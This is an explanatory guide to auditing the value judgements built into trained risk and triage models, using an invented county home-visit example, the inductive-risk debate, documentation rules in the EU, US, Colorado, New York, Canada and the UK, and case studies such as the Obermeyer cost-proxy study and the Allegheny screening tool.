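# Auditing the value judgements in trained risk and priority models

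## Where value judgements enter a risk or priority model

A risk model estimates the probability that something will happen to a person, such as a heart attack, or that the person will do something, such as commit another offence after leaving prison. A priority model, or triage model, scores people to rank them for a scarce service, treatment or inspection. One model often does both jobs, because an agency can rank people by their estimated risk. Doctors have long used risk scores. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) describes how courts increasingly use them at sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

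Someone has to decide what a risk or priority model should predict and which of its mistakes are tolerable. These decisions are value judgements, because they depend on what matters and to whom, and evidence cannot settle that. The person making them may not notice that they are value judgements. For example, a programmer may choose hospital admissions as the outcome to predict just because the hospital's data arrived in a clean file. A reasonable colleague with the same evidence could have chosen a different outcome, and different people would have received help as a result.

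A post-hoc audit examines a model after training, whether or not anyone is using it yet. By then, the value judgements have already been turned into numbers. An auditor can find them more easily by knowing where they enter, from the original problem to the action someone takes based on a score.

### A county and its home visits

Take an invented county that wants to send home visitors to residents who need help. It trains a model on old case files and gives each of 2,000 people a score of either 60% or 10%. It then flags everyone with a score of 60% for a visit. The residents fall into two groups of 1,000, and later checks establish who really needed help:

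| | Need help | Do not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 60% | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Group A, score 10% | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Group B, score 60% | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Group B, score 10% | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The two groups fare differently under this model, which matters for fairness, but group A is enough to define the basic measures.

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. In group A, 400 of 1,000 people need help, so it is 40%.
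- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the county flags. Of the 600 who do not need help, it flags 240, or 40%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the county fails to flag. It misses 40 of the 400 who need help, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 360 of 600, or 60%.

The false positive rate is the chance that a resident who needs nothing gets a visit anyway. It is easy to confuse with the share of visits that are unnecessary, which is what a home visitor would notice. In group A both are 40%, but only because the number of people flagged and the number without need both happen to be 600.

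A model is calibrated if, at every score, the share of people who have the outcome matches the score, so about 60% of people with a score of 60% have it. The county's model is perfectly calibrated in group A, where 360 of the 600 people with a score of 60% have the outcome, as do 40 of the 400 with a score of 10%. If the county instead gave everyone in group A the group's base rate of 40% as a score, the model would still be perfectly calibrated there, but it would be useless for deciding whom to visit. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, make the same point about any model that returns only a group's base rate, so they also ask that a model be able to separate people who have the outcome from people who do not.

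### From the problem to the action

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) found value judgements at six stages of making models that predict reoffending: framing the problem; deciding what data to use and what the model should be competent to do; balancing accuracy against explainability; choosing a conception of fairness; choosing the outputs; and deciding how open to be at deployment. Eaglin, a legal scholar, had already found that developers of such tools make normative judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment. The county's model goes through much the same stages, plus a few that Biddle does not list separately.

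The county begins by choosing to predict who needs a visit. It could instead have asked which sort of visit helps people most, or why so many residents need help, and either question would have led to a different model or to none. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues that the core ethical dispute over risk assessment in criminal justice is about its purpose, and that arguments over bias and accuracy alone miss this. An audit that starts from the finished score can overlook the choice of problem, because every test of the score takes that choice for granted.

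The next value judgement is the choice of target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No database records who needs help, so the county has to use a stand-in, such as an emergency admission within a year or a past caseworker's decision to open a case. Admissions include falls and strokes but largely miss loneliness, while past decisions reflect what caseworkers cared about at the time. Cancer care has an equally wide range of possible targets. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (Bak, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project whose models will predict survival under each treatment and also aspects of quality of life, such as side effects and sexual well-being. A tool that predicted only survival would implicitly rank the treatments by survival and leave out quality of life.

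The choice of data and features belongs to Biddle's stage of data decisions. The county chooses which years of files to use and which facts about a person to include in the model. Including prior contact with social services probably improves the predictions, but it also means that the model has a record of families who once asked for help and none of families who could pay for private help.

Then the county, or more likely its contractor, sets the training objective, or loss function, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimize. It may count all errors equally, or count a missed person more heavily than a wasted visit. Biddle's stages on accuracy and fairness both apply here, since a developer can write a fairness requirement into the loss function. Sterkenburg (2025) points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Biddle does not discuss the choice of loss function itself,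 although it is closely tied to the choice of outputs.

Designing a model's output means deciding what the score expresses and how finely it is divided. Suppose the model gave 300 of the 600 flagged people in group A a score of 80% and the other 300 a score of 40%, and someone merged them into a single band to keep the form simple. The merged score of 60% is still calibrated, since 360 of the 600 people (240 plus 120) are in need. But a county with staff for only 300 of these visits would reach about 180 people in need by picking at random from the merged band, when it could have reached 240 by using the finer scores.

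The county decides the last two stages, the threshold and the action. It flags anyone who scores at or above the threshold. If it lowered the threshold to 10%, it would miss nobody in group A but make 600 unnecessary visits there instead of 240. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a judgement, deliberate or not, about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary visit. That depends on the action. If the visitor is a nurse offering free equipment, a false positive takes an hour of the nurse's time. A false positive is more serious if the visitor is an inspector who can open an investigation, even though the table of counts would be the same.

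Biddle's final stage also falls here. The county can tell residents their scores and the reasons for them, or keep both to itself.

### The argument from inductive risk

The threshold is the plainest case of an argument that philosophers of science have had since the middle of the last century. Its best-known form is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they must judge whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a toxic ingredient in a lethal quantity with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Anyone would want far more certainty about the drug, and the ethical judgement behind that difference is part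 of the inference.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this possibility of accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth "inductive risk". A county that treats a 60% score as enough to justify a visit takes this risk 600 times in group A.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad an error would be, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs to be much surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist cannot serve both by simply declaring the batch safe or unsafe, but can by reporting a probability, which the physician and the vet can each weigh against the harm an error would do.

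Builders of risk models now hold a version of this view, in which the model only predicts risk and policy determines the response. Petersen and colleagues argue that estimating risk is a purely statistical task, while deciding what to do about it depends on subjective preferences among outcomes. They add that keeping the two apart is practical, because an agency may not know its threshold in advance or may change it over time, and sometimes a human decision-maker reads the score without any formal threshold. On this view, the county's developers make no value judgement by reporting 60%, but the county makes one when it sends the visitor.

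Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of *p* is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for the probabilistic view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel has since defended Jeffrey's side for an idealised reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and who, in Dressel's view, need not make ethical judgements. That may well be right, but it helps a county very little, since its developers are not idealised reasoners and the probabilities they report result from a long series of practical decisions.

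Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes this point with a case from toxicology. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxins for two years. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers for that study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time, although the slides were the same. The seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed about how to classify what they saw and settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that reading. Calling every borderline growth a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and invites needless regulation, while calling none of them tumours exposes the public to more harm. The regulator who later receives the probability cannot undo the pathologists' choice.

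Case files also have borderline entries. Suppose that 90 of the 360 people in group A who scored 60% and needed help were doubtful cases, and that the staff who labelled the files had counted them as not needing it. Then only 270 of the 600 people in that band would count as needing help, and their calibrated score would be 45%. A county that visits everyone above 50% would visit none of the 600 instead of all of them. Whoever wrote the labelling instructions would have decided whether these people were visited, without any change in the county's policy.

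The choice of features has a similar effect. Petersen and colleagues define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome *given the features the model receives*. A model with more features may give a person an 80% risk while one with fewer gives 60%, and both can be calibrated. A developer asked to "just report the probability" therefore still has to choose which probability to report.

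Two further answers concern the handover from expert to policy-maker. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but revives its conclusion by examining the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Someone chose such a form when they gave the county's scale only two values. Hicks, reviewing a collection of essays on inductive risk, reports that Havstad and Brown criticise two well-known models of scientific advice for assuming that experts can defer value-laden decisions to policy-makers. Even the decision to pass on a prediction can involve inductive risk. Bak and colleagues ask how certain a cancer prediction must be before a doctor is obliged to share it with the patient, given that weak evidence may confuse more than it clarifies.

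Jeffrey's reply is still partly persuasive. It is strongest where one result serves many users with different stakes, as with the physician and the vet. A company that sells a single score to forty counties is in that position, and it should report fine-grained probabilities and let each county set its own threshold. Jeffrey noted that in industrial quality control the intended action is usually clear from the context, and a model built for one county's home visits is closer to that case. Leaving the threshold open doesn't remove the value judgements from the score in either case, and an auditor who examines only the threshold will miss most of them.

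### What an audit might recover

*Retrospective* value transparency is openness about which values motivated the designers, or influenced them without their noticing. *Prospective* value transparency is openness about how relying on the model is likely to affect things people care about, and which values would justify relying on it. How useful each is to an auditor depends on how the value entered the model.

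Looking back works fairly well for the formulation of the problem. The county's developers can say why they chose admissions as the target and what else they considered, and their answer will usually show what they were prepared to sacrifice. Looking back works only partly for inductive risk. Developers can state how heavily they weighted each kind of error, but they measured those errors against labels, so the measurements won't show whether the labels themselves are wrong. To check the labels, somebody has to collect separate evidence about what happened to people.

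The hardest source of value judgements to catch is specification gaming, in which training satisfies the formal objective in a way nobody wanted. One system for classifying skin lesions learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because malignant lesions were more often photographed next to one. The county's model could do something similar if one district office had ticked "needs help" on every file to protect its budget. The model would learn to favour that office's clients. Nobody would have decided this, so there would be no record of a decision, and trying to anticipate the problem would help only if someone thought to check scores by office.

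An auditor might therefore be trying to recover any of three things, and a finding about one does not by itself establish anything about the others.

The choices made in building a model are historical facts. For example, its developers may have chosen emergency admissions as the target and 60% as the threshold. An auditor may find these choices in records or, when records are missing, identify some of them by testing the model.

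A set of values is consistent with the model's behaviour if it would make that behaviour reasonable, and several sets nearly always would. A county that considers missing a person exactly as bad as a wasted visit would flag the same 800 residents as a county that considers it five times as bad, so an auditor cannot tell from the flags alone which view the county holds.

The values the makers intended are a separate question. Perhaps the county never compared the two errors and chose 60% because it had staff for 800 visits. Sterkenburg borrows an example from the philosopher Ward, in which a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly. He cites inequality in care, which would justify the vote, but his real motive is profit. Nobody could work out that motive from the text of the bill. Sterkenburg also warns against reading an ethical motive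 into every technical decision. Engineers often have good, purely scientific reasons for preferring one learning method to another, even though other values come in when they put the method into practice. An auditor who writes that a model "values" cheap visits over missed people should make clear whether this describes the model's effects or its makers' motives.

Training fixes the target variable, the data, the features and the loss function, including any fairness requirement inside it, so the county must train a new model to change any of these. It can change later choices without retraining. Someone accepts the trained model after judging its test results good enough for the purpose, and the county can revisit that judgement at any time. It can also move the threshold, replace the inspector with a nurse, tell residents more, or apply post-processing, which means changing a model's scores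 or thresholds without retraining it.

The grouping of scores falls in between. Merging bands is easy at any stage, but splitting them again requires the finer scores. If the contractor kept only "60%" and "10%", the county would have to rerun the original model on all 2,000 files.

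## Getting the records: what must be documented and what access reveals

An auditor who wants to recover the county's finer scores has to ask the contractor for the original model. Much of an audit consists of requests like this, and what the auditor receives will be evidence about only some value judgements. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access each party usually has. A company examining its own model has everything, including the training data. An organisation that uses another company's model has the logs and settings but not the model's internals, and an outside regulator starts with only the inputs and outputs. A county that buys its model therefore cannot answer many of an auditor's questions even if it wants to.

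### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An auditor who can see only the model's outputs submits real or invented files and records the scores and flags. If two files differ only in whether the person has had contact with social services, and one scores 10% and the other 60%, the model relies on that fact. The auditor can also find the threshold by comparing scores with flags. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least this level of access, because it provides evidence about the model in use without requiring the developer to expose trade secrets. But outputs alone cannot identify the target variable, since a score of 60% looks the same whether the model predicts hospital admissions or caseworkers' decisions. The auditor also cannot calculate error rates or test calibration without knowing who needed help.

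To compare a model's errors across groups, an auditor needs scores together with outcomes and group labels, as in the county's table of 2,000 residents. The auditor can then calculate that 60% of the people flagged in each group needed help, but that the county missed 10% of those in need in group A and 40% in group B. From these figures the auditor can tell which fairness criteria the model meets, but not whether anyone chose them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used this kind of data, obtained through a public records request, to examine COMPAS, a reoffending score used in US criminal justice.

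Totals for each group can be enough to provide evidence of discrimination. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax administration's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only counts of correct and mistaken decisions by group, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

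Small samples are a bigger problem. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a reoffending model, using data on about 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia. The true gap between the shares of Black and White people predicted to reoffend was 7 percentage points. The audits identified the wrong group as disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. They also found that an agency could add random noise to its group totals to protect privacy and still give auditors reliable results if the sample was larger than 5,000. An agency that refuses to share individual files on privacy grounds can therefore usually share totals.

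Access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is of limited help to an auditor. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, the auditor can see how much each fact counts. But suppose the developer had counted each person in need three times in training, to make missing them matter more. A resident with a 10% chance of needing help would then score 25%, because 10 people in need out of 100 would count as 30 out of 120. Ordinary training in a county where need was more common could produce the same weights, so the auditor could not tell whether they reflected a value judgement or a fact about the population.

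In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained automated auditors to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. Access was decisive for a different task, catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. These were toy models with five inputs, so the results may not carry over to a large medical model. They do suggest that an auditor measuring group differences should negotiate for more test cases before seeking access to the weights, unless there is reason to distrust the answers.

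An auditor who has the training data can try the alternatives, for example by retraining the county's model on caseworkers' decisions instead of admissions and counting who gains and who loses a visit. The auditor also needs to know the type of model, the objective and the settings because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many different models. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, auditors who rebuilt the reoffending model needed about 160% more data to come close to the original results, since they had to use most of it for retraining. A single missing feature could also mislead them if it was important. Even a perfect reconstruction shows only which options were open to the developer, who may never have considered them.

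To learn the reasons for a value judgement, an auditor needs design records: specifications, minutes, internal test results and the code that sets the training objective. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to such records "outside-the-box". Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts using an objective that counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Anyone who read the objective could have questioned that weight at the time. The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation.

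Records can be wrong or out of date, so the auditor has to check them against the model. If a memo gives the county's threshold as 50% but the logs show no visits to anyone scoring below 60%, somebody changed the threshold later, and the auditor also needs to find out why.

### Model cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Many current documentation rules resemble it. Their template covers the model's intended use, its data and its performance for different groups. It also includes the threshold the developers chose, with their reasons for choosing it and for reporting some performance measures rather than others. Full answers would reveal a good deal about how the developers weighed errors, but the template gives less coverage to why the model predicts one outcome rather than another.

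Developers often leave the most useful parts of a model's documentation blank. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Medicine has a similar gap. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022), Lu, Sattler and colleagues counted at least 15 guidelines on what to report about medical models, and noted that developers rarely report many of the recommended items, for published models or for those already in use.

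*Introducing the Team Card* (Modise, Avanaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes also documenting the people who build a model, including their training, backgrounds and outlook, because these shape design choices. This record would help an auditor decide whom to interview. The interviews would still be necessary, because an auditor could know that three cardiologists built a model without knowing which error they thought was worse.

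### What the rules require in writing

The table shows whether a developer or agency that did the minimum under each rule would have to reveal three central value judgements.

| Rule | Target variable | Cost ratio | Fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes, with reasons | Not directly | Partly, through the choice of metrics |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 assessment | No | No | No |
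| US certified health records | Usually, without reasons | No | Yes, in the developer's own terms |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | No | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | The city sets the measure |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Not necessarily | No | No |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Not necessarily | No | No |

The EU's AI Act requires the most documentation. Its requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide on benefits and those that triage emergency patients. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the key design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the metrics used to test accuracy and possible discrimination. The provider must also explain why the performance metrics suit the system. A contractor that trained the county's model on admissions would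 have to record that choice and the reason for it.

Annex IV also requires providers to document trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. A provider could comply without recording how many unnecessary visits it would accept to avoid missing one person. The documentation is for regulators, so an outside auditor may never see it.

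Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies that use high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, and how people can complain. The county would have to mention the risk of a wrongful investigation, but not how it weighed that risk against the risk of missing someone in need.

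Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, the document most likely to exist in Europe is a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. According to Cen and Alur, it describes the processing, its purposes, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. It may therefore state a model's purpose, but it need not give a threshold.

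Since January 2025, the US health department has required developers of certified health record software to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include what the output is, whether the tool uses race as an input, how the developer tried to make it fair, and how it performed on measures of validity and fairness. They do not include the reason for choosing a threshold. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so an auditor should check which version of the rules applies to the software. Any copies of the disclosures that a hospital saved in 2025 are worth requesting either way.

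Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes. In 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed extending the ban to clinical algorithms. Modise and colleagues report the objection that health professionals could not evaluate every algorithm they use, especially when most are proprietary. The final rule of 2024 requires "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require a specific document, but a hospital that has made these efforts should at least have a list of its tools.

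Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI act with a less demanding law. The 2024 act never took effect, and the new law applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the replacement moves away from prescriptive assessment requirements and towards disclosure and consumer rights. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must give the organisations that use their systems a general statement of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. A developer can supply all of this without mentioning a target variable, a cost ratio or a fairness criterion.

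An organisation that builds a model only for its own use does not have to give anyone this documentation. The law also exempts technologies used for fraud prevention, which may include models that score benefit claimants for investigation. More usefully for an auditor, developers must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years.

Colorado is still writing the detailed rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires a developer that withholds information to cite its legal authority. A developer that invokes trade secrets must still find a way to satisfy the law. The department issued a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US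 Chamber of Commerce that businesses have only a statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A vague description of a model's limitations would probably not count as such a violation.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, instead prescribes the measurements. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. According to Cen and Alur, the required figures include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The county flags 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so group B's impact ratio would be 0.33. It would still be 0.33 if nobody flagged in either group had needed help. The published figure therefore reflects the city's choice of measure, and the employer never has to say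 which kind of fairness it was aiming for. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18, though the law leaves employers so much discretion that the rest were not necessarily breaking it.

Canada's federal institutions must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. When Cen and Alur described it in 2024, it had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers determine the system's impact level, which sets the safeguards the institution must have. Many of the mitigation questions are about whether a process exists, such as testing data for bias, and an institution can answer "yes" without giving the result or the standard it applied.

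UK government policy, though not statute, requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public. A record covers why the department uses the tool, what alternatives it considered, how staff use the output, and what the risks are. The entry on alternatives can help an auditor find out how the department framed the problem. A record may also explain the target or the balance of errors, depending on who wrote it.

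### A specimen from the Dutch register

A fairly detailed public record can leave out the value judgements, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch national Algorithm Register does. The model labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the machine-translated English version, describes the model's purpose, its 15 data points, its main data sources and the staff who check each label.

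The city wants to prevent unlawful benefits, and it acknowledges that investigations can be "annoying" for people who are entitled to help. But it never weighs the two kinds of error against each other, and it gives no threshold or error rates. It says the model can assess applications "better than a staff member", without giving any figures.

The city writes that for almost all sensitive characteristics "the developed model treats different groups more equally than it does now". The city does not say which characteristics were the exceptions or what it means by "equally". Because the comparison is with existing practice, the statement could be true even if the model still treated groups very differently.

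Smart Check's target is unclear. The city trained the model on historical data to find patterns associated with applications that "required further investigation". That phrase could mean applications in which investigators found a problem, or those that a caseworker had thought suspicious, in which case the model would learn to repeat caseworkers' suspicions.

The entry also describes a pilot from April to July 2023 as if it were still going on, with a decision to follow, yet it lists the model as "out of use" with an end date of September 2023. The last edit was in September 2025, but the page still lists the advantages without any results from the pilot. An auditor should next request the human rights impact assessment, which the city lists without a link.

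### What the Stanford audits required

When the documentation is insufficient, the auditor has to collect evidence, and Lu and colleagues recorded the work this required. They audited two models at Stanford's hospital system that predict death within about a year. Clinicians use such predictions to decide whom to approach about advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient would want near the end of life. The software company Epic built one model, which used 46 inputs, and Stanford built the other, which used 13,189.

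Epic's documentation offered two thresholds. The company had selected 15% for the share of true cases it caught and 45% for its positive predictive value. Most of the rules above don't require this much detail, but each hospital must still decide which of the two measures matters more. The auditors made their own value judgement when they used the lower threshold in primary care, where patients are less ill, and the higher one for hospital patients.

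Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians, "Would you be surprised if [patient X] passed away in [Y years]?" and counted "no" as a positive case. The answers are a rough substitute for recorded deaths. In earlier studies, answers to this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within 6 to 12 months. In primary care, the team sent 79 clinicians chocolates and questions about 386 patients, and received 338 usable answers. Clinicians would not have been surprised by the deaths of 68 of these patients. Epic's model flagged 25 of the 68, a false negative rate of 63%. Some of the misses may reflect a difference in time frame, because the primary care question asked about death within two years and the model predicted death within one.

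The scores were also hard to get. Epic's model produced new predictions every day, but the team could not retrieve past ones, and only an employee with special access could extract the current ones. For cancer inpatients, the auditors had to compare scores from a single day in June 2021 with clinicians' answers from August 2021 to March 2022. An agency can prevent this problem by storing each score on the day it acts on that score.

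Among the cancer inpatients, clinicians gave a positive answer in 13 cases involving Hispanic or Latino men whose race the records listed as "Other". Epic's model flagged none of them. The model may have underestimated these men's risk, or the clinicians may have overestimated it. The clinicians' answers alone were not enough to show which. Several other groups had fewer than ten relevant patients, too few to support any conclusion.

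The audits took an average of 115 person-hours for each of three hospital settings, spread over eight to ten months. Analysis took about 48 hours, and collecting answers from clinicians took about the same. The team thought it could repeat an audit in about 75 hours. Of the ten decision-makers surveyed, eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. Stanford already had its patient records in a standard research format, so a county starting from case files should allow more time.

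### What to ask the developer

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that people who evaluate AI systems should state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. Developers should have to do the same, and these questions are a start:

- Which recorded outcome does the model predict, which others did you consider, and why did you reject them?
- Did you count some errors, or some people, more heavily in training?
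- Who set the threshold, and how many false positives would they accept to avoid one false negative?
- Which fairness measures did you calculate, including any you did not report, and which did you choose before seeing the results?
- Which other versions of the model did you test, and do you still have them?
- What has changed since launch, and can you supply the scores as they stood when staff acted on them?

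Sometimes developers write a document to justify a choice they have already made. The clearest sign is a late date, as when a rationale for the threshold first appears a month after launch. Other signs are that the developer gives reasons only for the option it chose, or reports only the fairness measure on which the model does best. A threshold that flags exactly as many people as the staff can visit probably came from the staffing budget, even if the developer calls it a balance between competing harms. People do sometimes write up honest reasons late, so the auditor should ask for earlier drafts, minutes and the version history before concluding that the reasons came after the choice.

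## Testing what the model predicts, what it uses and how its scores are shown

Whatever reason a developer gives for a choice, an auditor can find out what the choice does by making it differently and comparing the results. The basic method has four steps:

1. List the decisions that went into the model, including any that the developer treated as purely technical.
2. For each decision, build an alternative that someone could reasonably have chosen at the time.
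3. Rerun the model with only that decision changed, retraining it if the decision is one that training fixes.
4. Count the people whom the change affects, and check how well each version predicts.

Before changing anything, the auditor should rerun the original and check that its scores match those of the model in use. Keeping the number of flagged people the same also helps, because an alternative that flags more people will nearly always find more people in need.

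Suppose an auditor retrains the county's home-visit model on caseworkers' past decisions instead of emergency admissions, and again flags 800 residents. Group A's visits fall from 600 to 540 and group B's rise from 200 to 260. The number of people affected can be much larger than this net shift of 60 visits. If 110 people in group A and 40 in group B lost a visit, while 50 in group A and 100 in group B gained one, the outcome changed for 300 people. Some of these changes might have happened without the new target, since retraining on a slightly different sample of the same files also changes who ends up just above the threshold. The auditor can estimate how many people swap by chance by retraining the original model a few times on such samples.

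### Cost or illness

The best-known test of a target variable comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors, and use commercial models to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had the model's scores, inputs and objective, and the patients' later records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those of their patients who scored above the 55th.

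The model used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did well when judged against actual costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 that next year and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration only against costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients at the same score. These gaps arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps due to poorer access to care or less trust in it. A model that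 predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

The paper's most quoted figure is that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. A hospital should not expect the same change from a new model, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

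To get a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained each model in the same way but with a different target. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
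|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Comparing the models' accuracy doesn't show which target is right, because each model predicts its own target better than the other does. The choice depends on what the programme is for. The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting costs, since reducing them was one of the programme's aims and the rest of the industry predicted them too. But evidence suggested that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead.

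The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients of its own. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and training process the same but replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

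The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators did when they wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its Impact Pro model. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their complaint that relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had better access to care. The regulators told the company to show that the model was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

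An auditor who cannot retrain a model can still use the first half of this method, which requires only the existing scores and a second outcome closer to the programme's purpose than the target variable.

### When the target is an agency's own action

A medical bill records what a health system did for a patient. Many other target variables also record an agency's actions, such as an arrest, a confirmed allegation or a caseworker's decision to open a file. A model trained on such records predicts how the agency will respond to a person, which may differ from what the person does or needs.

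The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has a target of this kind. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, with the help of the tool's score from 1 to 20. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score plays no part in those cases. The model predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates.

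Its developers explained this choice in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Removal from home is directly observable, and they considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't decide on removals, so they cannot bring about the predicted outcome simply because they trust the score. The first version also scored the chance that someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. The county dropped this score because people report families for many reasons, and many reports do not call for protective services.

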